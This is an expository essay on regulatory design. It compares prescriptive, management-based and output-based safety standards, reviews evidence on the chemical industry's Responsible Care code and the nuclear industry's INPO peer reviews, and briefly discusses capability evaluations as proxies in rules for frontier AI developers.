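# Input-based and output-based standards in industrial self-regulation, and their use in rules for AI developers

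## Standards for what a firm does and standards for what results

A safety standard is a rule that a firm must meet, or promises to meet, so that its work does less harm. An input-based standard governs what a firm uses, does or plans, such as the equipment it installs, the steps its staff follow and the analysis it writes before it starts. An output-based standard, which regulators usually call a performance standard, sets a measured result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, trace this idea to the Code of Hammurabi, which required a builder to make the walls of a house solid but let him choose how. Governments and self-regulating industries write both kinds of standard. Anyone drafting rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now faces the same choice.

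Suppose workers in a small plant clean metal parts with a solvent whose vapour harms the liver. A regulator could order the owner to fit a ventilation hood of a given design over every tank. It could instead order the owner to find out where vapour escapes, write a plan to control it and train staff to follow the plan. Or it could cap the concentration of solvent in the air, send an inspector to measure it and let the owner decide how to stay under the cap.

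The hood rule is a prescriptive standard, also called a technology or design standard, which names the equipment, method or step that the firm must use. The plan rule is a management-based standard, which requires a firm to analyse its risks, write a plan and, usually, follow it, but does not fix what the plan contains. Both are input-based, because an inspector could confirm compliance with either without testing the air. Only the cap on concentration is output-based.

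The hood is an invented example, but real planning rules for chemicals exist. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes one that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, adopted in 1992 for firms that use more than a specified quantity of highly hazardous chemicals. The rule is meant to prevent accidents rather than limit daily exposure. A firm must analyse each process separately and rank the processes by factors such as the number of workers at risk and any past incidents. It must then write operating procedures for normal running and emergencies, certify them every year and arrange a compliance audit every three years.

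### Planning, acting and output

Coglianese and Lazer derive the three forms of standard from the stages of a firm's work, which are planning, acting and producing outputs. Some outputs are the private goods the firm sells. Others affect society, such as dirty air or injured workers, and firms tend to produce too many of the bad ones because other people bear the harm. All regulation tries to change these social outputs, but a rule can apply at any of the three stages. Management-based standards apply to planning, prescriptive standards to actions, and output-based standards to the outputs themselves.

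Rules that govern a firm's planning are the least familiar kind, and food safety provides a full example. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued regulations that require meat and poultry processors to run a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A processor draws a flow chart of its plant and lists what could contaminate the food at each step. It then identifies the critical control points, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It also decides how often to check each limit, what to do when a reading breaches it, and how to keep the affected meat off the market, and it keeps records for inspectors. The firm chooses the limits, and the department does not approve the plan beforehand. But the department can later find the firm in violation if the plan falls short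 of the regulation or if contaminated food leaves the plant.

Disclosure rules are harder to classify. Coglianese and Lazer count a duty to publish information as a basic form of management-based standard when it is meant to make managers notice risks and change what they do. When it is meant only to inform the public, they treat disclosure as the goal, and the regulator still has to choose a type of rule to achieve it.

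### One cause or the whole problem

The three stages leave no obvious place for a rule that simply forbids causing the harm. A later scheme includes such a rule. Coglianese (2019) presented the scheme in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, on behalf of a US National Academies committee that had studied pipelines and offshore oil and gas. It classifies rules along two axes: whether they concern means or ends, and whether they target a single contributor to the problem (micro) or the problem as a whole (macro).

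| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro: one contributor | Prescriptive: install a particular type of valve; inspect equipment at a set interval | Output-based: keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit; show that everyone can leave a building within a set time |
| Macro: the whole problem | Management-based: analyse threats, run a safety programme and revise it at intervals | General duty or liability: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards; avoid a transport accident |

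General duties and liability for damage are thus rules about ends. They leave the firm great freedom and can back up the other kinds of rules. But penalties follow only after something has gone wrong, and an order to prevent an accident does not help a firm that does not know how to prevent it.

The grid also helps distinguish management-based rules from performance-based ones. Officials often call both "performance-based", presumably because both leave the firm to choose its methods. In The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, Coglianese and Thomas Menzies, who directed the committee's staff, object that a management rule does not require a firm to achieve any particular result. A firm could plan carefully, carry out the plan, have an explosion and still comply with such a rule, whereas the explosion would violate an output-based standard that prohibited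 explosions.

### Outcomes and the proxies that stand in for them

An outcome is the harm or safety that a rule is meant to affect. In the solvent plant, the outcome is liver disease, which may take years to appear and may have other causes. The inspector uses a meter to measure vapour concentration, which is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome. It is a good proxy only to the extent that it tracks what workers inhale. For example, a meter by the door may read low while a worker leaning over an open tank inhales a high concentration.

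Most output-based standards rely on proxies, which Coglianese and Lazer accept. They consider such a standard workable when government can cheaply measure either the social output or something closely correlated with it. The proxy can even be an input. For example, a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without a detector in the chimney. This works at every plant because the correlation comes from chemistry.

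In other cases, results are a worse measure of a firm's own conduct. The Agriculture Department tested meat for Salmonella alongside its planning rules. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the test standard exceeded the department's powers because it measured, at least in part, contamination already on the raw meat when it reached the processor. Even an accurate test result could therefore reflect another firm's conduct.

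Proxies also differ in how closely they relate to the outcome. In their summary of a 2002 workshop of US regulators and academics, Coglianese and colleagues contrast a rule against injuries from aircraft crashes with a rule that aircraft have enough engine power to climb quickly to cruising altitude. Engine power is far easier to test, but it is only one of many factors in safety, so a manufacturer could satisfy the rule and still build an unsafe aircraft.

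The proxy is even further removed from the outcome when that outcome is a rare disaster. A monitor in a smokestack can measure emissions continuously, but no instrument can directly measure a nuclear plant's risk of meltdown. Regulators must rely on predictions, such as computer simulations of the plant, so judging whether the firm complies depends on trusting the model's assumptions. Coglianese lists another drawback of output-based rules, "teaching to the test," in which firms improve the measured quantity and neglect the rest.

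A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, especially dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems. The score is an output of training, in the sense that training produced the ability it measures, but it is not itself a harm. Whether harm follows depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and what an attacker could already do without it. The same ability may also help a defender find a vulnerability before an attacker does. A legal limit on the score would therefore be an output-based standard, but the score is only an indirect proxy for harm.

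### Two questions for choosing a standard

In 1993 President Clinton directed US federal agencies to set performance objectives rather than prescribe behaviour where feasible. A decade later, Coglianese and colleagues observed that many regulations still specified particular technologies and procedures. Coglianese and Lazer's account of when each form works suggests that agencies had reasons beyond habit for writing regulations this way.

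They start by assuming that gathering information and enforcing rules cost nothing, in which case any form of standard would work. Government could write an endlessly detailed prescriptive code and amend it with every new invention, measure every harm exactly and tax it, or judge every firm's plan instantly. In practice each of these is expensive, and the firm usually knows more than government about how to get a given result but has no particular motive to reveal that knowledge or use it for the public. The problem is to put the firm's knowledge to use at the lowest total cost, and how to do that depends on two questions.

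The first question is whether government can measure the social output, or a closely correlated proxy, at reasonable cost. The second is whether the firms are alike. Coglianese and Lazer count firms as alike if most of them operate in similar ways and their technology stays much the same over time. Firms with near-identical plants that they rebuild every two years would not count as alike.

| Can government measure the output cheaply? | Are firms alike and stable? | Suitable standard | Reason |
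|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Output-based or prescriptive | Either can work; output-based is usually cheaper, because firms may find a better method than the one an official would choose |
| Yes | No | Output-based | One prescribed method would cost too much at some plants and achieve too little at others |
| No | Yes | Prescriptive | Government can afford to identify one good method, since it will serve every plant for years |
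| No | No | Management-based | Government can neither check the result nor name the method, so it makes the firms that know their own plants do the analysis |

Food processing falls in the last row. Traditional inspection by sight and smell misses microbes, laboratories can test only a limited number of samples, and some meat must leave the plant before the results come back. But the last row is also where a standard can most easily have no effect. A management-based rule works only if government can make firms take the public's interest seriously when they plan, and then carry out plans that cost them money. Coglianese and Lazer analyse those two incentives separately.

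The test gives necessary conditions, other things being equal, and Coglianese and Lazer allow that planning rules may sometimes work better than requiring a known technology, even where firms are alike. A regulator can also combine types of rule. The Agriculture Department kept limits on E. coli and Salmonella alongside its planning rules, so that each could make up for the other's gaps. The National Academies committee found that every regulator it studied in the pipeline and offshore industries of North America and the North Sea used all types of rule, including prescriptive ones. It also found little systematic evidence on which designs work better. The two questions are best treated as a well-reasoned theory. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate it with three cases, but none of the works discussed here reports a broad statistical test of it.

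### What the firm may choose and what an outsider can check

A prescriptive standard, such as a requirement to install a hood over solvent tanks, leaves the firm the least room to choose its methods and is the easiest to inspect, because the inspector only has to check that the hood is there. However, it gives the owner no reason to look for anything better, even if a different solvent would remove the hazard altogether. Under a cap on vapor concentration, the owner may change the solvent, enclose the tanks or move the work outdoors, and an outsider needs only a reliable reading to check compliance. If no reliable reading is available, the owner can still choose the method, but outsiders can't verify that the firm is meeting the cap.

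How much discretion an output-based standard gives a firm depends on how tightly it is drafted. The workshop that Coglianese and colleagues summarise compared two possible rules for plants growing beside railway track. One would require the railway to keep them from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, and the other would require a gap of at least three feet. The loose rule gives more discretion to the railway and also to the regulator, who has to judge what counts as a hazard. Anyone can check the tight rule with a tape measure. If an output-based standard is tight enough, it is prescriptive in effect. A rule on the performance of a single pump may allow only one machine, and Coglianese points out that where only one method can achieve the required result, the firm has no more flexibility than if the rule had named that method. A broad safety target for a nuclear plant can also become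 restrictive if the regulator dictates the simulation the operator must use to prove that the plant meets it.

Not every firm wants the freedom. Searching for a method costs money, and some small firms would rather receive instructions.

Under a management-based standard, an outsider has to check both whether the firm follows its own plan (compliance) and whether the plan is good enough (adequacy). Records and site visits can settle compliance, but judging adequacy takes something close to the firm's own expertise. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by the US General Accounting Office, which found that the Agriculture Department had inspectors in every plant under its charge, but that these inspectors typically lacked the technical knowledge to evaluate HACCP plans.

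More specific drafting can narrow this gap, but it has drawbacks. A Massachusetts rule on toxic chemicals requires firms to show a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify ways of using less, which is hard for an inspector to check. The federal Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents is easier to check because it lists eight matters, from initial start-up to equipment inspections, on which a firm must write clear operating instructions. But each item takes away some of the flexibility that was the reason for choosing a planning rule, and a firm can cover all eight and still write bad instructions.

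### Inputs and outputs in contract theory

Economists have studied the same choice as a problem between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and knows more about the job. The principal can reward the agent's actions or their results.

Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Input versus output incentive schemes*, compared monitoring an agent's input with monitoring output. Their agent is the residual claimant, the party that keeps whatever remains after paying everyone else. According to Goodhue (1998), in *Input Control and Common Risk*, they found it better to monitor output, because able agents work harder when nothing distorts what they gain from extra effort. Khalil and Lawarree (1995), in *Input Versus Output Monitoring*, showed that the principal should monitor output when the agent is the residual claimant, but input when the principal is. A principal who can choose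 both the residual claimant and what to monitor would keep the remainder and monitor input.

White and Hanley (2016), in *Should We Pay for Ecosystem Service Outputs, Inputs or Both?*, apply this kind of theory to a regulator that pays farmers to conserve native vegetation. If the regulator knows every farmer's costs, a contract on inputs (land and effort) and a contract on the ecological result are equivalent. If it doesn't, input contracts save public money in their model. Suppose that setting aside a field costs one farmer 100 and his neighbour 160, and the regulator cannot tell them apart. To enlist both on the same terms, it must pay each of them 160, which gives the first farmer a surplus of 60 that economists call an information rent. A regulator that contracts on inputs can adjust the mix of land and effort in the offer meant for the high-cost farmer, so that the low-cost farmer gains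 less by posing as him. It can't do this with a contract on results, which leaves the mix to the farmer. White and Hanley grant, however, that payment by results draws on what farmers privately know about conservation.

*Specific knowledge and performance measurement* (Raith, 2008) considers an agent who knows things about the consequences of his actions that the principal does not. Paying him for inputs exposes him to the least risk, because bad luck with the result doesn't reduce his pay. But he will use his knowledge efficiently only if his pay depends on output, since an agent paid to carry out listed actions gains nothing from knowing that an unlisted one would work better. Raith concludes that a contract should generally use both measures.

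These models fit safety regulation only roughly. The models concern payments between two parties, whereas a regulator mostly threatens penalties, and the people at risk are often third parties. Khalil and Lawarree's comparison, as Goodhue explains it, also assumes that monitoring input and monitoring output are both feasible and cost the same. That assumption fails for rare disasters. Raith's result applies best to safety regulation, because it identifies what a prescriptive standard wastes.

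A faulty measure of output weakens the case for paying by results. The model in Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) can account for the common practice of paying fixed wages, even where good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. A machinist paid by the piece, for example, will make more pieces but may take less care over each. The count is a proxy for what the employer wants, and the difference between the two matters more as the reward for the count grows.

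### Who writes the standard

Industries and firms can also set standards in any of these forms for themselves. Self-regulation covers the rules that an industry or firm writes, monitors or enforces for itself, with or without government backing. In the weakest form, a firm makes a public pledge and polices itself. A trade association may go further and write a code for all its members. Government can also publish criteria and let firms volunteer to meet them, as the European Commission did with its Eco-Management and Audit Scheme for environmental management. Many firms complied, but Coglianese and Lazer warn that some may adopt such programmes for public relations, since nobody makes them carry out their plans.

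Government plays a larger part when it requires firms to write their own rules, as under HACCP. Some scholars call this arrangement "enforced" or "mandated" self-regulation. Government may also license a private body to write or check the rules. Massachusetts uses a modest version of this for toxic chemicals, where a state-authorised planner must certify each firm's plan.

A rule can take any form at any of these degrees. An association of solvent users could require its members to fit hoods, write exposure plans or keep vapour below a limit, and a ministry could require the same. Management-based standards blur the distinction because government writes the duty to plan and the firm writes the plan. The distinction still matters when a scheme fails. Members may ignore an association's code because the association never expels anyone, in which case rewriting the code to require results instead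 of plans would change little. Or they may follow the code faithfully and still have accidents because it requires the wrong things.

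## The chemical industry's Responsible Care code

Responsible Care is a code that chemical trade associations impose on their members, and economists have measured its effects more closely than those of most such schemes. It began in Canada, where in the early 1980s Dow Canada asked people living at different distances from its plants what they thought of the company. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, report that people within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, while people farther away judged it by the industry as a whole. Running clean plants therefore did little for Dow's reputation with most Canadians, and an accident at another firm could damage it.

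The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of policy on Responsible Care in 1979, but members did not have to sign it. Some refused, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would hold them to it after an accident. In 1984, a poll showed wide distrust of the industry, and a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The association made the statement a condition of membership that year, launched the programme in 1985 and later wrote six codes of practice with 152 elements.

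Bhopal also damaged the industry's reputation in the United States. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, adopted its own version of Responsible Care in October 1989. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, though not all made it a condition of membership.

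### What members promised

The American version had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The pollution prevention code called for each firm to make an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases, giving preference first to source reduction", with recycling second and treatment third. It did not specify how large the reduction had to be. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a firm could comply by phasing out a solvent or redesigning a process, but also by using less paper in its offices. Other codes required firms to audit the environmental performance of their suppliers and customers, and to train them where necessary, but set no level of performance for the audited firms to reach.

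King and Lenox conclude that the codes "set standards for inputs but not for outputs". Most of the practices were management-based standards. A firm had to perform certain functions and employ certain specialists, but chose its own targets and how to reach them.

Enforcement was weak. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote, partly because antitrust law often restricts how far competitors may punish one another. The association had recently begun to contact slow members and offer them help, which one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By contrast, INPO, the nuclear operators' own safety body, had the backing of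 a federal regulator that could order a plant to shut down.

The Canadian association went further, making members report their emissions from 1993 and bringing in outside verification from 1994. According to Moffet and colleagues, it also asked one company to leave for neglecting the programme's public outreach requirements.

### Measuring members against non-members

Since 1987, US factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes the figures in its Toxic Release Inventory. King and Lenox used the 1987 to 1996 reports from 3,606 chemical plants, which belonged to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of these firms were members of Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the plants.

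King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, because adding up the pounds released would have treated methanol like phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon. They divided the pounds of each chemical by the threshold at which a firm must report an accidental spill, then added up the results. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so those amounts counted equally.

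Large plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others, so King and Lenox estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each narrow sector and year. A plant's score was the gap between its actual and predicted emissions, and a firm's score was the average across its plants, weighted by their size. Improvement meant a fall in the score from one year to the next.

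Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year at the firm level. The difference is statistically significant but small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of the yearly changes. King and Lenox then repeated the comparison with a separate baseline for each firm, to remove any lasting differences between firms that their other measures had missed. The estimate was in the same direction but no longer significant. This second method can measure the code's effect only from the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the code slowed its members' improvement, and are more confident that it did not speed it up.

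King and Lenox also checked whether the code had improved the whole industry. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. One possible explanation they give is that the code turned the attention of activists and neighbours towards firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the code's effect, because it also led non-members to improve.

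### Joining for cover and shirking behind the name

Economists had predicted that a code without penalties would fail because of adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection occurs when outsiders cannot tell members apart and the association does not turn bad performers away, so the dirtiest firms gain the most from joining. Moral hazard arises after a firm has joined. A member shares in the group's reputation whatever it does, but pays the full cost of its own pollution control, so it is tempted to do less. A code needs stricter admission to counter adverse selection, and inspections and penalties to counter moral hazard.

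King and Lenox found clear signs of adverse selection. In 1990 members were dirtier than other firms of similar size in the same sectors, and they were concentrated in the dirtier sectors. Firms that joined later were dirtier than those that stayed out. Members' slow improvement is harder to interpret, because they may have shirked or may have been the firms that found pollution hardest to cut.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the two. They looked at a firm's other plants for something that would push the firm to join but would not itself change pollution at the plant they were studying. If local regulators force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, membership costs Dow less because it already has to do part of the work, so all its plants are more likely to come under the code. But the pressure in New Jersey gives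 Dow no direct reason to cut pollution at a plant in Louisiana. If pollution at the Louisiana plant rises or falls when circumstances elsewhere draw Dow into the programme, the change is probably an effect of membership. For firms with a single plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger relied on other predictors, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before the code existed.

The method assumes that conditions at one plant do not directly affect pollution at another. That would be false if Dow's engineers applied in Louisiana what they learned in New Jersey. The statistical checks showed no evidence of this, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge that no test can prove such an assumption.

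Their working paper covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In a simple regression, membership was associated with roughly a quarter more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. After they corrected for firms' choice to join, the difference shrank to about 5% and was no longer significant, with a plausible range from 2% lower to 12% higher. The version they published in 2013 uses a larger sample of 3,278 plants and finds that members' plants emitted, on average, 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants of non-members. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset roughly four years of that decline.

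The evidence for adverse selection is the more consistent of the two. It appears in both King and Lenox's membership data and the drop in the working paper's estimate after the correction. But "joining for cover" describes only part of it, because the American association dates from 1872 and imposed the code on existing members. About 89% of the member plants in the working paper's data belonged to owners that had joined the association before the programme began. Most of the dirty firms were already members, and the code gave them a better reputation without making them improve their performance.

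The best evidence for moral hazard is the 15.9% rise in pollution, because it remains after correcting for which firms joined. The two estimates differ enough to cast doubt on the exact figure, but neither shows the reduction that the code promised. The rise does not prove that managers deliberately shirked. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that regulators may have watched members less closely, which would also have weakened the pressure on them.

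### The industry's reply and outside certification

Canadian members of Responsible Care reported cutting their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999. They also reported that releases of heavy metals to water fell by 74% and emissions of known carcinogens by 72%, while output grew. Moffet and colleagues believe that Responsible Care helped extend these cuts beyond a few leading firms, but they also credit government reporting rules, a separate government programme on toxic substances and legal limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

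Without a comparison group, such figures are weak evidence of the code's effect. In the United States, toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly 50% over the years that King and Lenox studied, and most firms were not members. A crude comparison between members and non-members can also mislead. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data, average air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among members during the 1990s and by only 2.6% among non-members. But these averages depend heavily on a few very large polluters, and the members' advantage disappeared once Gamper-Rabindran and Finger accounted for each plant's size, sector and past pollution.

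Another reply was that the critics were describing a programme that no longer existed. A defender quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new security programme included third-party verification. He added that the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. From 2005 the American association required every member to be certified by an outside auditor.

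King had reason to welcome the change, since he lists impartial evaluation of compliance among the marks of an effective programme in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. Yet certification does not seem to have reduced pollution. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared how emissions changed at members' plants and at other chemical plants after the requirement. They also corrected for firms' choice to join. On average, they found no statistically discernible effect on emissions.

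One likely reason is that auditors checked whether a firm's management system met the programme's technical standard. This kind of certification tests compliance but largely leaves the firm to decide what level of performance is adequate. A firm could therefore pass with orderly records, trained staff and a modest target of its own choosing, and still emit as much as before.

### Procedures, penalties and who bears the harm

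Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years, 1988 to 2001. They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar-looking non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both methods show fewer accidents under a code that relied on promises about procedure and had no numerical targets, outside checks or expulsions.

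Who bears the harm may explain the difference. An explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and injures its own workers, so a manager who learns a better safety procedure has good reason to use it even without a threat from the association. Toxic releases mostly harm the neighbours, and cutting them often costs the firm more than it saves. This fits Coglianese and Lazer's warning that planning rules need incentives behind them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest another explanation, that managers put process safety first because the Bhopal disaster prompted the code.

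The pollution prevention code required firms to have a programme for reducing waste but set no emission limits, and the association imposed no sanctions. These two weaknesses probably made each other worse. If the association had been willing to expel members, it could have expelled a firm that had no programme. But it would have had no clear case against a firm whose programme covered office paper while its toxic releases rose, because that firm had arguably kept its promise. An emission limit would have made the breach obvious, but without a penalty, firms would still have been free to ignore the limit.

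Separating the two causes requires a case in which one changed and the other stayed the same. The 2005 certification rule came close, because it added an outside check but kept the input-based form. The rule had no visible effect, which is evidence against the view that missing checks were the whole problem. This is weaker evidence about sanctions, because an audit deters a firm only if failing it has consequences.

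The Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary 33/50 programme was the opposite case, with numerical targets but no penalties. It was named after its national goals of cutting certain toxic releases by 33% and then by 50%, although firms chose their own pledges. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite evidence that participants in the chemical and metal industries also polluted more than comparable firms outside the programme, which suggests that a target alone is not enough. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe economists as sharply divided over whether voluntary programmes reduce pollution at all. A trade association could test the effects of targets and penalties separately by introducing an emission limit in some sectors and expulsion for failed audits in others, then comparing both groups' reported releases with those of members still under the old rules.

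## How nuclear operators rate one another through INPO

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident warned that "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety". It urged the industry to set and police its own standards as well, according to StoneTurn, a consultancy that reviewed safety in the nuclear industry in 2011. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979.

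INPO writes standards for running a nuclear plant, sends teams to see how well each plant meets them, and scores each plant. It describes this work in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, which has 22 members.

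### Why each utility had a stake in the worst plant

INPO's founders believed that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees draws on more than a hundred interviews to give the first in-depth account of what they did as a result. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan suggests that they were right to worry. It halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and led Germany to abandon nuclear power, as Camacho (2026) points out in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

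The utilities also had a financial interest in one another's safety. The Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, requires all reactor operators to contribute if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that Three Mile Island made the utilities realise they were in effect insuring one another. Rees adds that they wanted to avoid stricter regulation by the NRC.

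But the chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care suggests that a shared fate does not give a utility enough reason to spend money on its own plant. INPO therefore needed a way to find the weakest plants and pressure their owners.

### How a plant gets its score

INPO visits each plant about every two years, alternating full peer reviews with smaller visits. The full reviews follow the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international body to which INPO belongs. Before a visit, evaluators study the plant's data and watch staff work during a busy period, such as a refuelling shutdown.

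A full team has 18 to 25 members. Some are INPO staff and others are peers who do similar jobs at other companies' plants. A maintenance supervisor from one utility, for example, may judge how another maintains its pumps. INPO expected the industry to lend it about 650 peers for short assignments in 2025. Industry employees on longer loans make up about a third of INPO's technical staff.

The team compares what it sees with INPO's performance objectives and criteria, which cover 15 areas, including maintenance, training, radiation protection and how a plant learns from events elsewhere. Evaluators watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and, where they can, observe refuelling, start-ups and fire drills. They also assess the plant's safety culture, meaning the values and behaviour that make nuclear safety the overriding priority.

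If the team finds a large enough gap, it writes up an "area for improvement", according to an INPO executive in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO also gives the plant an overall score from 1 (best) to 5. The team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting and often adds hunches about problems that have not yet affected the plant's results. INPO later checks whether the utility has made the corrections.

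The chief executives of other utilities also learn the result. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO announced winners and losers to them, a practice that StoneTurn's summary of the book calls "management by embarrassment". The Oil & Gas Journal also reports that all plants receive grades at a conference of chief executives. INPO sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' collective insurer. It says the results affect members' insurance rates but doesn't say by how much. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

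If a utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive can approach the utility's chief executive and then its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. Rees recounts how INPO got the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania replaced. The NRC had ordered the plant to shut down in 1987 after finding that operators had slept on duty, so the company already needed the NRC's permission to restart when INPO pressed it.

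Unlike many of the Agriculture Department's food inspectors, people who run reactors can judge both whether another plant's procedures are adequate and whether its staff follow them. NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

### Standards for conduct, indicators for results

INPO's criteria are mostly input-based, because they concern how people plan, train, maintain equipment and make decisions. Its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) applied the same approach to a company's culture. Its guidelines add detail but don't prescribe methods, so most of the system is management-based. INPO is stricter after serious events or adverse trends, when it may issue recommendations that every member must act on. It calls its evaluations "performance based", although much of what the evaluators examine is conduct.

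The industry's indicators, by contrast, measure results. They include unplanned shutdowns (known as scrams), the availability of safety systems such as emergency cooling pumps, and workers' collective radiation dose. They also include the capacity factor, which is the electricity a plant generates as a share of what it would generate if it always ran at full power. Members send INPO operating data every month. Each of INPO's monitoring leaders watches about six plants for signs of decline, and a worsening record can lead to extra visits or a recovery plan. INPO thus uses results to decide which plants need attention and finds out what has gone wrong by observing staff.

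A year after Three Mile Island, US reactors ran about 60% of the time, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), but by 2010 the industry's capacity factor had been above 90% for three years. At the end of 2024, the median capability factor, a related measure that leaves out losses beyond the plant managers' control, was above 93%.

INPO gives less detail on the other indicators. It reports that radiation doses and industrial accidents are near their all-time lows and that safety systems have become measurably more reliable and available over the past decade, but it gives no 1980s figures for comparison. Scrams fell to record lows for two years, then rose in late 2023 and early 2024. INPO also wants to halve the number of consequential events from its 2021 level and admits this "is proving to be challenging".

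These measures differ in how closely they track safety. A scram puts demands on safety equipment, so fewer scrams mean fewer chances for that equipment to fail. A high capacity factor is a weaker sign of safety, since a reactor may run all year either because nothing broke or because its owner put off an inspection.

### Whether INPO caused the improvement

StoneTurn reports that the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO central to the nuclear industry's transformation, and perhaps the most important part of it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* says INPO succeeded partly because it deals with workers, managers and senior executives.

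These claims are hard to test because every US nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, unlike in Responsible Care. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The model makes the claims more plausible but does not replace a comparison group. INPO itself cites adverse trends that reversed after it intervened, such as a rise in significant engineering events in 2014. But INPO intervenes when results are unusually bad, and unusually bad years tend to be followed by better ones anyway.

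NRC regulation is the most serious rival explanation. After the accident the NRC ordered plants to write new emergency procedures, and in 1983 it issued new rules on reporting events. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* emphasises these regulations and stronger enforcement, and traces any safety culture in the industry to the protest movements that opposed new plants. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, credits both INPO and the NRC, along with the utilities' own culture and the NRC's greater focus on risk. INPO and the tougher federal rules began at almost the same time, so their effects cannot be separated by dates alone.

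Some critics thought neither body was doing enough. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the government watchdog group POGO counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that operators had still not made, affecting at least 62 plants.

Plant closures explain part of the rise in the average. If eight reactors run 80% of the time and two run 40% of the time, the average is 72%. Closing the worst two raises it to 80%, although no reactor has improved. But closures alone could have raised the industry's average from 60% to over 90% only if the surviving reactors were already running over 90% of the time in 1980.

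Market reform gave owners another reason to improve. A regulated utility could usually recover its costs from customers, but a company selling power in a competitive market loses revenue whenever its reactor is idle. Companies also bought struggling plants, and StoneTurn credits Entergy with turning Pilgrim, a Massachusetts plant that had been due to close, into a high performer on safety. However, competition among generators spread mainly from the late 1990s, so it cannot explain earlier gains.

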